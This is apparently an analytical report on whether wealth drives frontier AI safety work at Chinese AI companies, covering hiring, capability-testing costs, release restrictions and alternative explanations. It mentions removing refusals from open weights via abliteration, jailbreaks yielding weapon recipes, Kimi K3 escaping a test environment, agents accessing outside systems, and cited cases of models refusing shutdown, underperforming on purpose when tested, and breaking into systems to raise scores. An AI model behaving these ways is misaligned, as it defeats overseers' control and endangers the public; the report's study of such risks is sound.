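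### What 1,604 job postings can show

Job advertisements could help fill these gaps, because even a company that keeps its research private has to describe the people it wants to hire. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, collected 1,604 postings from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and DeepSeek in June 2026. It found that the large platform companies pursue a wider range of research, while the startups mostly focus on language models and products based on them.

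Epoch AI's appendix records whether each company was hiring in eight areas: coding, role-play, robotics, science, cars, image and video generation, voice, and wearable devices. The number of areas marked "yes" is a simple measure of how broad a company's hiring was.

| Company | Areas with at least one posting, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 8 |
| ByteDance | 7 |
| Zhipu | 6 |
| MiniMax | 4 |
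| Moonshot | 3 |

The giants' job postings cover the most areas, which fits the idea that richer companies can afford work without an immediate return. But Zhipu is only one area behind ByteDance, even though it had not yet raised its $4 billion when Epoch AI collected the postings. Zhipu's robotics jobs were part of a new unit for exploring unfamiliar research ideas, so a company with limited money can still choose to fund speculative work.

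All eight areas could lead to products, so a company that hires in all of them may just see many ways to make money. For example, Alibaba was looking for someone to build a voice assistant for cars, but that is little evidence of whether it would pay for biological-risk tests that no customer has asked for.

None of the eight areas is safety, so the table can't be used to compare safety hiring. A posting for someone to monitor dangerous agents might appear under coding or under no heading. The table also records only whether a company was hiring in an area, so one vacancy counts the same as 50. Epoch AI didn't include Tencent or Baidu, and it collected the postings before Tang's letter and both of ByteDance's announcements.

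Searching the original postings for "alignment" and "red team" would help find safety jobs, but someone would still have to read each description. Postings for ByteDance's old Alignment team would be false matches, while a posting for an engineer to contain AI agents might not include either term. Companies also leave postings up after filling a job, and may use one posting to hire several people. A useful count would record each posting's main duty, date and number of openings.

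Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies asked technical applicants for an average of 1.6 years of previous work, compared with 5.5 years at American labs. Hiring recent graduates can work well when experienced people are there to train them, but a new safety team may have few such people. More money can bring in senior researchers from abroad, as ByteDance is trying to do in San Jose. MiniMax, though a startup, was also recruiting abroad, with 16 openings in San Francisco.

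### Safety staff as a share of AI staff

Testing the share version of the hypothesis requires knowing what fraction of a company's AI staff work on frontier safety. Of the seven companies, only ByteDance has even rough figures for both safety hiring and AI staff, and they come from different years. UDN's *字節跳動徵才 強攻機器人* cites an estimate that ByteDance's Seed team might have more than 300 regular employees in 2025, possibly counting only mainland China. Ten safety researchers would be about 3 percent of 300.

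That percentage could be far too low, because it leaves out everyone moving in from the Responsible AI and chat teams, or too high, because Seed has grown since 2025. If Seed now has 1,000 employees, including ten existing safety researchers and the ten new ones, the share would be 2 percent. If it has 500 employees, including 40 existing safety researchers and the ten new ones, the share would be 10 percent. Both pairs of numbers are invented, but both are consistent with the public information.

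Seed's safety hiring can be compared with its other recruitment drives without knowing how large Seed is. In April 2026, Seed set out to recruit about 100 graduates from the class of 2027 to work on its models, according to Huanqiu's *字节Seed启动大模型校招,全球招募100位2027届AI人才* (2026). It also had nearly 100 openings in the United States in February, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance hiring for AI team in US*. The ten safety jobs equal about a tenth of the graduate drive, or a twentieth of the two drives together. The comparison is imperfect because Seed wants leading researchers for the safety team, and one of them could be worth several new graduates.

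The share of staff working on safety can't yet be compared across the startups. MiniMax had about 285 research and development staff in September 2025. If three of them worked full time on safety, they would make up about 1 percent of that staff, and one resignation would cut the share by a third. Numbers this small would make any ranking of the startups unstable even if the companies published full staff lists.

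Staff numbers also leave out computing power, which may be a larger expense. Inferential Gap reports that one OpenAI safety system, which checks how people use the company's models, has taken up to 16 percent of the total compute for some launches. A Chinese company with a similar system could spend heavily on safety while employing only a few people to work on it. Without chips, even a larger team might be able to do little more than write policies.

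## Dangerous capabilities: testing, restriction and outside checks

Testing whether a model could help a hacker or a poisoner takes few chips and, by a rough estimate, about $1 million. All three startups could have afforded that even before their largest fundraising rounds. Acting on the results can cost more, because the company may have to delay a release or sell a weaker product. In the second half of 2026, Zhipu, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all restricted their newest models in some way, and the two startups published more test results than the two larger companies.

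### What it costs to test a model

A developer first needs tasks that resemble real attacks. The British government's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has hacking tasks for every skill level. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes apprentice tasks, for people with less than a year's experience, and expert tasks, which typically require ten years or more. The most elaborate tests use a simulated company network. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced with CAISI, the American government's testing centre, describes one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

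Only people who know how to break into networks can build such a test. But a company can start with public benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University made from 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser.

Running the tests is cheap. The two governments gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens for each. That is at most a billion tokens, which would cost $4,500 at the output price that TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) gives for Alibaba's newest flagship model. At the end of 2025, ByteDance's Doubao was processing a billion tokens in less than two seconds.

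The developer also has to find out what the model can do without restraints. According to METR, American developers' early safety frameworks include tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, usually during training, before release and after release. For an open-weight model, these tests should cover a version with its refusals removed, because users can remove them too. Inferential Gap describes a fairly cheap way to do this, called abliteration, which suppresses the internal signals behind refusals without retraining the model.

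Biology is harder to test, because a correct written answer doesn't show that a novice could carry out the work. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tests on real laboratory errors, comparisons with human experts, and an outside evaluation by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A more direct method is to give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task, with one group using the model and the other using only the internet. If the group with the model does much better, the model probably helps.

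Outside testers can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not see. However, in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that outside reviews of AI companies were still far from independent.

The table gives a rough budget for one round of tests, based on specialists costing $300,000 a year, as in the earlier estimates of safety staff. The other quantities are guesses.

| Step | Assumption | Cost |
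|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 5 billion tokens at $4.50 per million | $22,500 |
| Writing new tasks | Four experts for six months | $600,000 |
| Trial with novices | 100 people for 40 hours at $50 an hour | $200,000, plus laboratory costs |
| Outside testers | Three people for three months | $225,000 |

The total is about $1 million, about 0.16 percent of Zhipu's current yearly research spending. In the first half of 2025, when Zhipu was much poorer, the same amount would have increased the company's loss by about 0.3 percent. Zhipu could have paid even if the true cost were five times higher.

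A startup might struggle more to find the specialists, especially in biology, where a mistake in designing a trial could be dangerous. It can get some help from governments. The British and American institutes published their results for Kimi K3 a week after its launch, and they presumably paid for the work themselves. Because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, they could run only some of their tests, so a developer that wants a thorough check has to cooperate with the testers.

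Lack of compute is a weaker excuse for skipping these tests. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot ran short of compute and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3. Customer demand caused the shortage, so Moonshot could have run a few billion tokens of tests on the same chips in the days before it let customers in.

### Zhipu delays the weights of GLM-5.3

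On 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu had trained it to do this by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was well behind Anthropic's Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks.

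Customers of Zhipu's coding products could use the model immediately. Zhipu planned to let selected security partners test it next, then open the API, and release the weights last. On its own service, Zhipu used a classifier and a program that monitors the model's reasoning to catch harmful hacking. The downloadable weights don't include these safeguards, so Zhipu also trained the model to resist abuse while still helping defenders.

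Abliteration could undo much of that training. Zhipu didn't say whether it would test an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, and it admitted that it couldn't control what people did with the weights. Inferential Gap also criticises the fixed date, since two weeks might not be long enough to finish the tests and repair vulnerable software. Zhipu's precautionary delay was only three days longer than Moonshot's delay with Kimi K3. Moonshot had released that model's weights 11 days after making it available on its own service, apparently without a safety reason for the gap.

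OpenAI and Anthropic have imposed more lasting restrictions. Organisations must register to use the two companies' models with the strongest hacking abilities (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

Still, the delay was a change for Zhipu. In June 2026, users could download GLM-5.2 even though two security companies had found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, Zhipu reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson, two journalists who covered the release decisions in November.

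Zhipu also had commercial reasons to draw attention to GLM-5.3's hacking ability, since a high CyberGym score helps to sell flaw-finding as a service. Zhipu claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source software for its maintainers. The company has some evidence that open models help defenders. The model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on American models blocked that work.

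Legal caution is another plausible motive, because a company that finds thousands of flaws in other people's software could get into trouble for mishandling them. Zhipu first listed its findings in a public ledger. Colville reports that it later removed the ledger from its website and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Outsiders lost one way to check Zhipu's claims as a result.

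### Moonshot and Tencent remove hacking material from training

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October, worse at hacking. It removed hacking material from the text and the practice environments used to train the model, but kept general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

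This method, called data filtering, suits open-weight models better than refusal training does. A user who removes a model's refusals gets access to whatever information it contains, but a filtered model should contain less. Filtering is still imperfect because a skilled attacker could train the downloaded model on hacking material, and a model that is capable at programming can produce some attacks without such training. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness."

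On Moonshot's internal hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5 percent. If the score is the share of tasks solved, K3.1 Pro failed twice as often as that version. But it still scored higher than its predecessor, K3, so Moonshot released a model that was better at hacking despite its precautions. Nobody outside the company had verified the scores.

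Moonshot had to produce a second version of the model for this comparison. Training one from scratch would have been very expensive, so it may have changed only the later stages of training or compared smaller runs. Either way, Moonshot used some of its scarce compute on a safety experiment, which the compute version of the economic-constraint hypothesis predicts a startup would avoid.

Moonshot had reasons to act besides concern about attacks. The British and American institutes had found in their July report that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. By September, Moonshot was reviewing its Kimi agents after researchers got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. The company announced the K3.1 Pro limits about a week after China proposed an export ban on some AI hacking tools, though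 Moonshot must have begun filtering before then. Press accounts of K3.1 Pro describe measures against hacking but none against biological weapons.

Tencent used a similar filter for Hy4, which it released on 4 November. The filter kept material on finding and repairing flaws but removed material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent also reported some conclusions from its own tests. Its security specialists found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of users breaking into software, and in other tests the model did not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

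Tencent is the only one of the four companies reported to have announced a biology result with its release. It gave its conclusion without the supporting numbers and promised a safety report later, along with the weights. Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* reported that Tencent planned to release the weights within days. If the safety report comes out at the same time, outsiders will have no chance to question it before people start downloading the model.

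Tencent had already released the weights of an early version, Hy4 Preview, in August. In the model card, *Hy4 Preview*, the company wrote that it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks." It was discussing faults such as overlong reasoning, which users can help a developer find. But releasing early is a poor way to find dangerous abilities in an open-weight model, because the company can't take back downloaded copies. If Tencent had not yet applied the filter in August, an attacker could use the preview instead.

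Tencent probably lost few sales by filtering. It already uses Hy4 in its WorkBuddy office software, and most office workers don't need help with hacking. Tencent also had its reputation to repair after disclosing in October that AI agents it used to test other companies' models had unexpectedly sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent said the agents did not run on its own Hunyuan models.

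### Alibaba keeps its best model closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing its weights. It promised smaller open versions and said the new model had better security measures, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Keeping the weights private can make a dangerous model much safer, because Alibaba can monitor requests, block users and fix weak safeguards. But a company could do all this without ever testing the model for dangerous abilities.

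Alibaba was closing its best models for commercial reasons long before the hacking worries of 2026. In September 2025, Qwen3-Max was available only through Alibaba's services, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Alibaba had kept its next flagships closed too and sold access to them through its cloud. Alibaba aimed to reach $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue within five years. Qwen4-Max would therefore probably have been closed even if nobody had worried about hackers.

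Alibaba published no technical report or model card when it launched Qwen4-Max, according to TecAdmin. A lack of money is unlikely to be the reason, since Alibaba tested the model on a wide range of coding and office tasks for the launch, and adding a public hacking benchmark would have cost almost nothing.

| Firm and model | Announced in 2026 | Restriction | Dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|
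| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Weights delayed for two weeks | Scores on public hacking benchmarks |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | Hacking material removed from training | Internal hacking scores with and without the safety measures |
| Tencent, Hy4 | 4 November | Offensive hacking material removed from training | Conclusions about hacking and biology, with a report promised |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Weights kept closed | No model card or technical report at launch |

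Ding and Anderson mention no equivalent decisions by ByteDance, Baidu or MiniMax. This doesn't prove that there were none, since a company can filter its training data or delay a model without announcing it. ByteDance's new safety department may change how the company releases models, but it had only started recruiting in October. Two of the four giants and two of the three startups are known to have made such decisions, so a company doesn't seem to need a giant's money to restrict its models.

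The order of the decisions also doesn't fit the cash version of the hypothesis. Zhipu and Moonshot acted before Tencent and Alibaba, which are much richer. Both startups had raised billions of dollars by then, so a company may still need some minimum amount of money to act. Above that minimum, being richer doesn't seem to have led Tencent or Alibaba to publish more.

### What independent tests found

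The restrictions are useful only if they make the models harder to misuse. Concordia AI tries to measure this with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests Chinese and American models and gives each one a separate risk index for hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

The index seems to combine a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which describes an early edition, reports that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four areas, even though they are among the most capable in the world. Those low scores would be hard to explain if the index measured only ability.

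In that edition, the highest index for any model was up from a year earlier by 31 percent for hacking, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The indices for Alibaba's Qwen, MiniMax and DeepSeek rose sharply and then fell, at least for hacking. Alibaba, a giant, and MiniMax, a startup, therefore followed a similar path. The clearest difference was between these Chinese models and the two American families.

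Concordia announced newer results in two headlines in its newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026). In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain some of the increase. Neither headline compares the giants with the startups.

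In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute that certifies AI models, tested and rated 15 open coding models, of which nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI (2026).

| Rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

The tests covered faulty code as well as misuse. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise got working attack programs from the models in 32.7 percent of attempts. Of all the outputs, 9.5 percent could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests when testers used advanced tricks to get around their safeguards. They resisted only 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

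The academy kept most results anonymous, but the totals allow a limited comparison. Eleven of the 15 models received a medium or high risk rating. Only six of the 15 came from Zhipu and DeepSeek, so at least five of the 11 must have been Alibaba's, which is more than half of its nine models. Zhipu's results are unclear because anywhere from none to all four of its models could be among the 11.

Even the worst case for Alibaba would be weak evidence about its current safety work, because the academy tested these models more than a year before Qwen4-Max, and several may have been different sizes from the same family. But Alibaba was already rich in July 2025, and its wealth had not made most of its tested models low-risk.

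### Why a weak model can look safe

A model can get a low risk score because its developer has worked hard on safeguards, or because it isn't capable enough to do much damage. The invented models below show how a low score can mislead. Each model's score is its dangerous ability multiplied by the share of harmful requests that get past its safeguards, a simpler formula than a real index would use.

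| Invented model | Dangerous ability, out of 100 | Harmful requests that succeed | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with poor safeguards | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Strong, with good safeguards | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Strong, with poor safeguards | 80 | 90% | 72 |

The weak model has the best score even though its developer did almost nothing to reduce its risk. The strong model's developer added protections that cut its risk from 72 to 20, but a ranking of finished models would place that model second. A poor company whose models lag behind could therefore look more careful than a rich one.

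In British and American tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 therefore looked less dangerous, but its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the tasks. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, which are active in the public versions.

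A fairer way to measure safety work is to compare a model with a version that lacks the protection, as Moonshot did to test K3.1 Pro's filter. Both versions should have similar general abilities, so most of the difference in their results should come from the filter. An outside tester would need access to both versions to confirm this. Tencent could provide the same comparison for Hy4.

Companies also can't rely on their models staying weak. According to Concordia AI, Chinese researchers tested seven leading models in late 2025 and found that none could get past real defences such as web application firewalls. By July 2026, K3 had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the simulated network. The British institute estimates that the best open models now match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared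 with six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). A developer that has done little safety work because its model is a few months behind has only those months to catch up.

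## What else could explain the pattern

Zhipu and Moonshot restricted their newest models before Tencent and Alibaba did, although the two startups are much poorer. But four decisions within about three months are very little evidence. The order could be due to chance, or to pressures that affected rich and poor companies alike.

### How much seven companies can show

Suppose someone ranked all seven companies by their frontier safety work and the four giants took the top four places. The three startups can occupy 35 possible sets of places, and only one puts them all at the bottom. If wealth made no difference and every order were equally likely, this result would have a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3 percent. Researchers often treat a result with less than a 5 percent chance as unlikely to be luck, so a ranking of these seven companies can meet that standard only if every giant places above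 every startup.

The test fails if even one company is out of place. The four giants and three startups form 12 giant-startup pairs, and the table counts those in which the startup did better. The last column gives the chance that the giants would do at least this well if wealth made no difference.

| Places the startups take | Pairs in which the startup did better | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 0 of 12 | 1 in 35 (3%) |
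| 4th, 6th and 7th | 1 of 12 | 2 in 35 (6%) |
| 3rd, 6th and 7th | 2 of 12 | 4 in 35 (11%) |
| 2nd, 6th and 7th | 3 of 12 | 7 in 35 (20%) |
| 1st, 6th and 7th | 4 of 12 | 11 in 35 (31%) |

For published dangerous-capability tests, the last row is about the best possible result for the hypothesis, because Zhipu came closest to the full standard. Moonshot has also published hacking scores, so the real ordering is probably worse for the richer companies than that row shows.

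The 3 percent figure also holds only if the person ranking the companies chose one measure beforehand. Someone who tried five unrelated measures would have about a 13 percent chance of finding at least one perfect ordering by luck.

The evidence is weaker still if the companies copied one another. If Tencent followed Alibaba and MiniMax followed Moonshot, there would be only five separate decisions, three by giants and two by startups. The chance of a perfect ordering by luck would rise to 1 in 10. Some copying is likely. In August, Inferential Gap expected Zhipu's staged release to put pressure on other Chinese labs with similarly capable models. Alibaba and Tencent also own shares in Moonshot and MiniMax.

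Even a perfect ordering would rule out only luck. It couldn't separate the effect of money from that of the giants' age or size.

### Did the money come first?

Comparing a startup with itself before and after it raised money removes some of these differences. The giants had been rich for years, so if they changed their behaviour in 2026, something other than new money probably caused it, and the same thing may have affected the startups.

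In May 2026, Inferential Gap reviewed the latest launch documents from eight Chinese developers, including Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and all three startups, and found no safety-test results in any of them. The table covers events around and after that review.

| 2026 | Money | Safety moves | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Zhipu and MiniMax list in Hong Kong | – | – |
| May | Moonshot has raised about $2 billion in the spring | – | A new government policy tells developers to control AI agents |
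| July | Zhipu raises about $4 billion | Zhipu announces its interpretability plan | Officials discuss export limits with developers; OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| August | – | Zhipu delays GLM-5.3's weights | Kimi K3 gets out of a British test environment |
| September | – | – | China publishes AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
| October | – | ByteDance creates a safety department; Moonshot limits K3.1 Pro's hacking ability | China proposes banning exports of attack-capable AI |
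| November | – | Tencent and Alibaba release models with weaker hacking abilities | China's economic planning agency promises new safety standards |

Zhipu fits the hypothesis best, because it delayed GLM-5.3's weights a month after its big share sale. However, it got the money and the government's attention at about the same time. On 7 July, four days before Tang Jie's letter about interpretability, Reuters reported that officials had been meeting AI companies to discuss export limits, according to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) lists Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies that regulators consulted.

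Zhipu's January listing had no such visible effect. The GLM-5.1 launch document, which Inferential Gap reviewed in May, had no safety results. But the listing raised less than a year's losses, so a defender of the hypothesis could reasonably say it wasn't enough money.

That defence doesn't work for Moonshot, which was already well funded at the end of 2025. It published no safety results with Kimi K2.6 and released K3's weights without a safety delay. Moonshot first restricted a model's hacking ability about ten months after it became rich. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that K3 had by then got out of a closed test environment at the British AI Security Institute. Moonshot may have needed money to build a safer version of its model, but having the money wasn't enough to prompt it to do so.

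MiniMax has been rich for as long as Moonshot and has made no comparable decision that outsiders know about. Unless it made one privately, having money wasn't enough to lead MiniMax to such a decision either.

Among the larger companies, Alibaba did some safety work before the events of 2026, including the report on alignment measures that AI Safety in China covered in 2025. But more money can't explain why Tencent limited Hy4's hacking ability, because it did so after a year in which its debts came to exceed its cash.

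Before June 2026, none of the seven companies was known to have limited a model's hacking ability or delayed a release for safety reasons. By mid-November, two of the four giants (50 percent) and two of the three startups (67 percent) were known to have done so. The increase was therefore slightly larger, by 17 percentage points, among the startups, whose finances had improved most.

Classifying one company differently can reverse that difference or greatly enlarge it. If ByteDance's new department counts as a comparable move, the giants' share rises to 75 percent, above the startups'. If Alibaba's move doesn't count, because it was already keeping its best models closed for commercial reasons, the giants' share falls to 25 percent. The before-and-after evidence is consistent with money having helped Zhipu, but it doesn't show that money changed what the startups did as a group.

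### Rules that reward content safety

Chinese companies may do little frontier safety work because regulators have them focus on political content and social issues instead. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, discusses this in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out how to approve them. Approval is now more like registration, but companies still have to run and submit many tests. Sheehan says political content and social issues take up the overwhelming majority of the staff time.

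According to Inferential Gap, the rules also cover only services offered to the public, not models that a company uses internally or weights that it uploads to a site such as Hugging Face. A company can therefore satisfy the regulator and still release a capable model that hackers can download.

Rich and poor companies can have similar records, as Alibaba and Zhipu do in the AI Safety Index, because both can do no more safety work once they have satisfied the regulator.

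China's rules about content can explain why the companies did so little safety work for so long, but not why several of them started doing more within a few months. Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 fits this explanation worst, because no Chinese rule required it.

The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first of its kind. If the standard requires tests for loss of control, both groups of companies should start publishing or submitting results. Wealth might then affect how thorough the tests are, but no longer whether a company runs them.

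### What the government signalled in 2026

Companies can also respond to rules they expect in the future. The Chinese government's warnings about severe AI risks have become more specific since 2024. In that year's AI safety framework, the government warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In the 2025 version, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the 2025 framework wasn't binding but could preview technical standards, and possibly regulations.

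Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, prepared it under the internet regulator's guidance, with help from companies and research institutes, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new framework is less speculative than the earlier versions. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) cites reports of models that refused to shut down, did worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke into real external systems to improve their scores. It also calls for research towards common principles on catastrophic risks.

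The framework probably influenced the companies less than the export proposal did, because it carries no penalty and its earlier versions had prompted little visible action. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed restricting or banning exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the proposed outright bans, which include AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading security defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself.

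The draft would also require export licences for the core technology, including the weights, of models that meet any of three conditions:

- at least 2 trillion parameters
- at least 10²⁶ calculations in training
- a place in the world's top ten on a recognised ranking

Open-source releases could get automatic licences. The ministry suggested that companies could report a release and go ahead immediately, though Colville points out that no procedure for this exists yet. Foreign customers could still use the models through an API or app without a licence.

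Companies have a commercial reason to weaken their models' hacking ability, because a model that falls under the ban can't go abroad at all, while one that only needs a licence probably can. The incentive is much the same for a giant and a startup, and it applies even to a company that isn't worried about catastrophe. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all had weaker offensive hacking abilities and better defensive ones.

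But the draft can't have started all this work. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro's limits only eight days later, which is too little time to filter training data and train a model on it. ByteDance's safety department also existed before the draft, since Concordia AI covered it in a newsletter on 15 October. The July talks are a more plausible trigger, because companies may have guessed then what the government would propose, although public reports of the talks don't mention hacking tests.

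Baidu fits this explanation worst. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), its ERNIE 5.0 is one of only four recent Chinese models with at least 2 trillion parameters, so the draft gives Baidu an obvious reason to prepare, but it has announced no similar restriction. Zhipu, which acted first, had no model that large.

The draft could also make companies publish less. Officials might put a model on the banned list because it scored high on a hacking benchmark, and safety performance is one of the rankings that can bring a model into the licensing system. A company that improves its safety work after the draft may therefore have a reason not to publish the results.

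### Founders, universities and owners

Zhipu's leaders were interested in severe risks before the company had much money. Tang signed an international safety statement in 2024, and the chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed one that year on red lines for AI. In May 2026, two months before the big share sale, Tang wrote that people should start thinking seriously about how to regulate AI. His post at Tsinghua University also gives him academic reasons to care about safety research and contact with people who work on it.

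If beliefs matter this much, a company whose leaders see catastrophe as far-fetched won't do much safety work, however rich it is. The newsletter Inferential Gap found this attitude among some researchers at Chinese companies and universities, who often trusted the government to step in if models became dangerous. It describes its sample as small, but the finding fits a survey in which 83 percent of people in China said that AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42 percent in the United States.

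Zhipu's history also shows the limits of this explanation. Its leaders signed their statements in 2024, but the company then failed to show that it had kept its Seoul commitments. A defender of the hypothesis could say that Zhipu had the beliefs first and acted on them when it could afford to. That reading is reasonable, and it is the best argument that money played some part.

Beliefs explain ByteDance's behavior less well. Zhang Xiaoyu, a researcher there, has written a book about a future in which AI is more intelligent than people. According to Inferential Gap, he and ByteDance's research team interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI catastrophe, in 2024. The company created its safety department two years later, so either these ideas took a long time to reach the people in charge or something else persuaded them.

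Shared investors don't explain the pattern well either. Alibaba and Tencent have stakes in both Moonshot and MiniMax, but only Moonshot is known to have restricted a model. If these investors had pushed for more caution, MiniMax would probably have done something similar.

### Foreign customers and the stock market

Foreign customers may expect safety work that Chinese customers don't. Zhipu, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Inferential Gap considered the European Union's AI Act the regulation most likely to influence Chinese companies in the near term, and expected several to hurry to comply before enforcement began in August 2026. Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights that month, but there is no evidence that European law was the reason.

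American state laws probably had less effect. The California and New York rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. ChinaTalk reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth of that amount by October 2026.

Selling shares can also make safety promises more valuable, because investors might worry that a scandal or a government ban would hurt the share price. Zhipu told investors in its prospectus that it was the only Chinese AI company to sign the Seoul commitments. Colville reports in *China's "Digital Sovereignty" Push Against US Tech; Anthropic's Safety Trap; Kimi-K3 Kerfuffle* that Moonshot was raising capital in July ahead of a possible listing within six months. This effect is easy to mistake for the effect of money, because listing brings a company cash and public scrutiny at the same time.

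MiniMax fits both explanations worst. It has a large foreign audience and a Hong Kong listing, so if foreign customers or shareholders were enough to prompt safety work, it should have been one of the first to do it.

Bad publicity doesn't always push a company to act either. An outside evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 found weak safeguards, but it got little attention in the Chinese press and no response from the company, according to Inferential Gap.

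### Open weights

A company that releases a model's weights may see less point in building safeguards, because users can remove them. Framework 3.0 acknowledges this problem and adds that developers can't repair every copy. Inferential Gap reports that staff at Chinese labs often said whoever deploys an open model is responsible for its misuse. Someone who believes this has little reason to spend money on weapons tests.

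Openness also has political support. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that roughly 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese originals, and that open weights have become part of China's geopolitical position. Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, thinks a major security incident could change the government's attitude. Such a change would affect every company, whatever its finances.

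Alibaba is the clearest exception to the open-weights explanation. It was rich and controlled Qwen3-Max, which it kept closed, but still left the chatbot vulnerable to an old, simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that the China Media Project, a research group, used the trick to get detailed recipes for explosives and a biological weapon.

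Releasing open weights can also make a company more cautious, because it gives the company more reason to filter its training data, as Moonshot and Tencent did. Openness therefore has a clearer effect on which kind of safety work makes sense than on how much a company does.

### How close the models are to the frontier

A company has little reason to test for dangerous abilities that its model is unlikely to have. By 2026, this was becoming less of an excuse. RANE reported in July that GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. A Lawfare article described Kimi K3 as roughly equal to the best American models of six months earlier. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm.

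Improved model capability explains the timing better than money does. Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Zhipu have very different finances, but they all built much more capable models in 2026 and then limited or delayed them. Improved capability also explains why most of the new measures concern hacking, the ability that has improved most visibly.

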